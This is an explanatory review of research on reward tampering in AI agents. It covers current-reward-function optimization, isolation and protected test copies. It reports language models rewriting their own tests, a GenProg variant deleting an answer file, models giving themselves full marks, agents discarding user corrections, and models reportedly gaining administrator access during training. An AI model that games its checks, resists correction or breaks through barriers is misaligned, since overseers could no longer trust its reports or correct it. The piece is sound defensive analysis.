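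The method did no better than the ordinary learner without clean data to start from. When the researchers raised the number of supervisors on the board from one to ten, a purely visual change, the agent detected hacks less reliably because its networks had never been trained on such boards. On the tomato task, the method succeeded only because the researchers supplied a model of the world that stayed accurate when the agent used the bucket. This fits the theory, in which judging the future by the current reward function doesn't prevent input tampering. The method would not stop the *CoastRunners* boat from circling the targets, since a reward model that had learned to reward hitting them would also reward circling them.

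Checks also take a lot of computation. With the default gridworld settings, one check takes 10,000 training updates, as many as the agent's whole training in the environment with the hack. Skipping the check for expected rewards kept training on the robots to between 1.8 and 4.2 times its usual length.

The agent foresees how learning will change its later behaviour, as a TI-considering agent does, so it probably also resists correction. Suppose the initial reward model wrongly favours rocks, and the user starts to reward diamonds. A copy that learns from the new rewards will collect diamonds, and the current model will score it poorly, so the agent will discard the user's correction. Opryshko and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that a badly calibrated reward model can entrench bad preferences.

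### What would have changed in three recorded cases?

None of these papers applies current-RF optimization to the recorded incidents, so what follows is inference from the definitions.

Wu and Tang's models, which learned to rewrite the tests of their own programs, are the most favourable case. A current-RF agent would still score its program by the old tests after changing them, so it would have no incentive to rewrite them. It could still special-case the old tests if it could see them. *MONA* would probably not have helped, at least where a model rewrote the tests and submitted its program in the same answer.

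One GenProg variant deleted the file of correct answers and printed nothing. Comparing its output with the file as it stood before the run would have denied it credit. But GenProg has no model of the world in which to try a variant, so it has to run the variant to see what it does, and by then the file is gone. A current-RF agent always adopts the reward function now in force, so with this design GenProg would have judged every later variant by the broken comparison. To be safe from such accidents, it would have needed to keep its first reward function, which in practice means saving a copy of the file.

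Current-RF optimization would have changed nothing for the small language models that graded their own answers. Their reward was whatever grade they reported, so the current reward function already gave a score of 1 to a future in which the model gives a bad summary full marks. This is input tampering, and the matching remedy is a reward based on the model's beliefs. The designer would have to read from the model's internals how good it believes its answer is. Even that would correct only insincere grades, and some of the models' overconfidence may have been honest error.

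### How language models are trained

Current-RF optimization needs a reward function that the agent can query about imagined outcomes, and a planner that uses the results to choose actions. Developers of language models often have something like such a reward function, since they can run a test suite or a reward model on any answer, but they lack the planner. The usual kind of training only reinforces answers according to the reward they received. If an answer rewrote the tests and the new tests returned full marks, the update makes such answers more likely, because it doesn't use the score the old tests would have given.

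The design has to be part of the training procedure, where the developer can enforce it. A model could plan in its written reasoning and might judge its plans by the current tests, but training would gradually remove this habit. If the model sometimes tampered, by accident or while exploring, those answers would get more reward than its honest ones.

Of the tested methods, the one by Opryshko and colleagues would be hard to transfer because a developer would have to train and run two more copies of a large model for every surprising reward. Decoupled approval needs no extra copies, and Uesato and colleagues designed it to fit standard algorithms, but the supervisor has to rate an answer that nobody has carried out. For a coding agent, the supervisor has to judge a set of commands without running them, which loses the main advantage of tests.

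### Would a protected copy of the tests do the same job?

A developer can also change the reward used in the training update. The model may edit whatever tests it finds, but the developer computes the score with a copy it can't reach. For reward function tampering, this produces the same score that an agent would get by keeping its first reward function, because both methods apply the original tests to the finished program. The only difference is that the agent predicts the results, while the developer actually runs the tests.

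Experiments by Atinafu and Cohen and by Wu and Tang suggest that using a protected copy works at present. It takes few resources, needs no planner, and would have preserved GenProg's answer file.

Current-RF optimization removes the agent's gain from changing the reward function. Isolation instead leaves the agent's objective alone and cuts the arrow from its actions to the reward function in the causal influence diagram. The arrow stays cut only while the barrier holds. Everitt and colleagues didn't expect isolation or encryption to keep working as agents improve, and an agent that still gains from tampering has a reason to get past either one.

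A model can learn to break through a barrier that rarely fails. If a training run contains a million attempts and one in 100,000 gets through, the model receives ten rewards for breaking in, and each makes another attempt more likely. The detector in REALab was a different kind of defence but failed in a similar way, working only until an agent trained against it. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models gained administrator control of an internal system during training. This suggests that capable models can already cross barriers their developers trusted, though nothing indicates that this system computed their reward.

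Kumar and colleagues are more hopeful about careful engineering and think isolation already works for many systems. A simulated game keeps its reward channel outside the game, and the computers that score a robot are often outside the area where it moves. Isolation is harder when the agent has to handle the same things that produce its feedback. A coding agent works with files and runs programs, and its tests are also programs stored in files. An assistant has to talk to the person who rates it, so that person can't be isolated from it.

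Training only on data collected beforehand would also remove the opportunity to tamper, because the agent can't act while it learns. But Kumar and colleagues expect developers to alternate between collecting data, training and deployment, and an agent can then influence the data for the next round.
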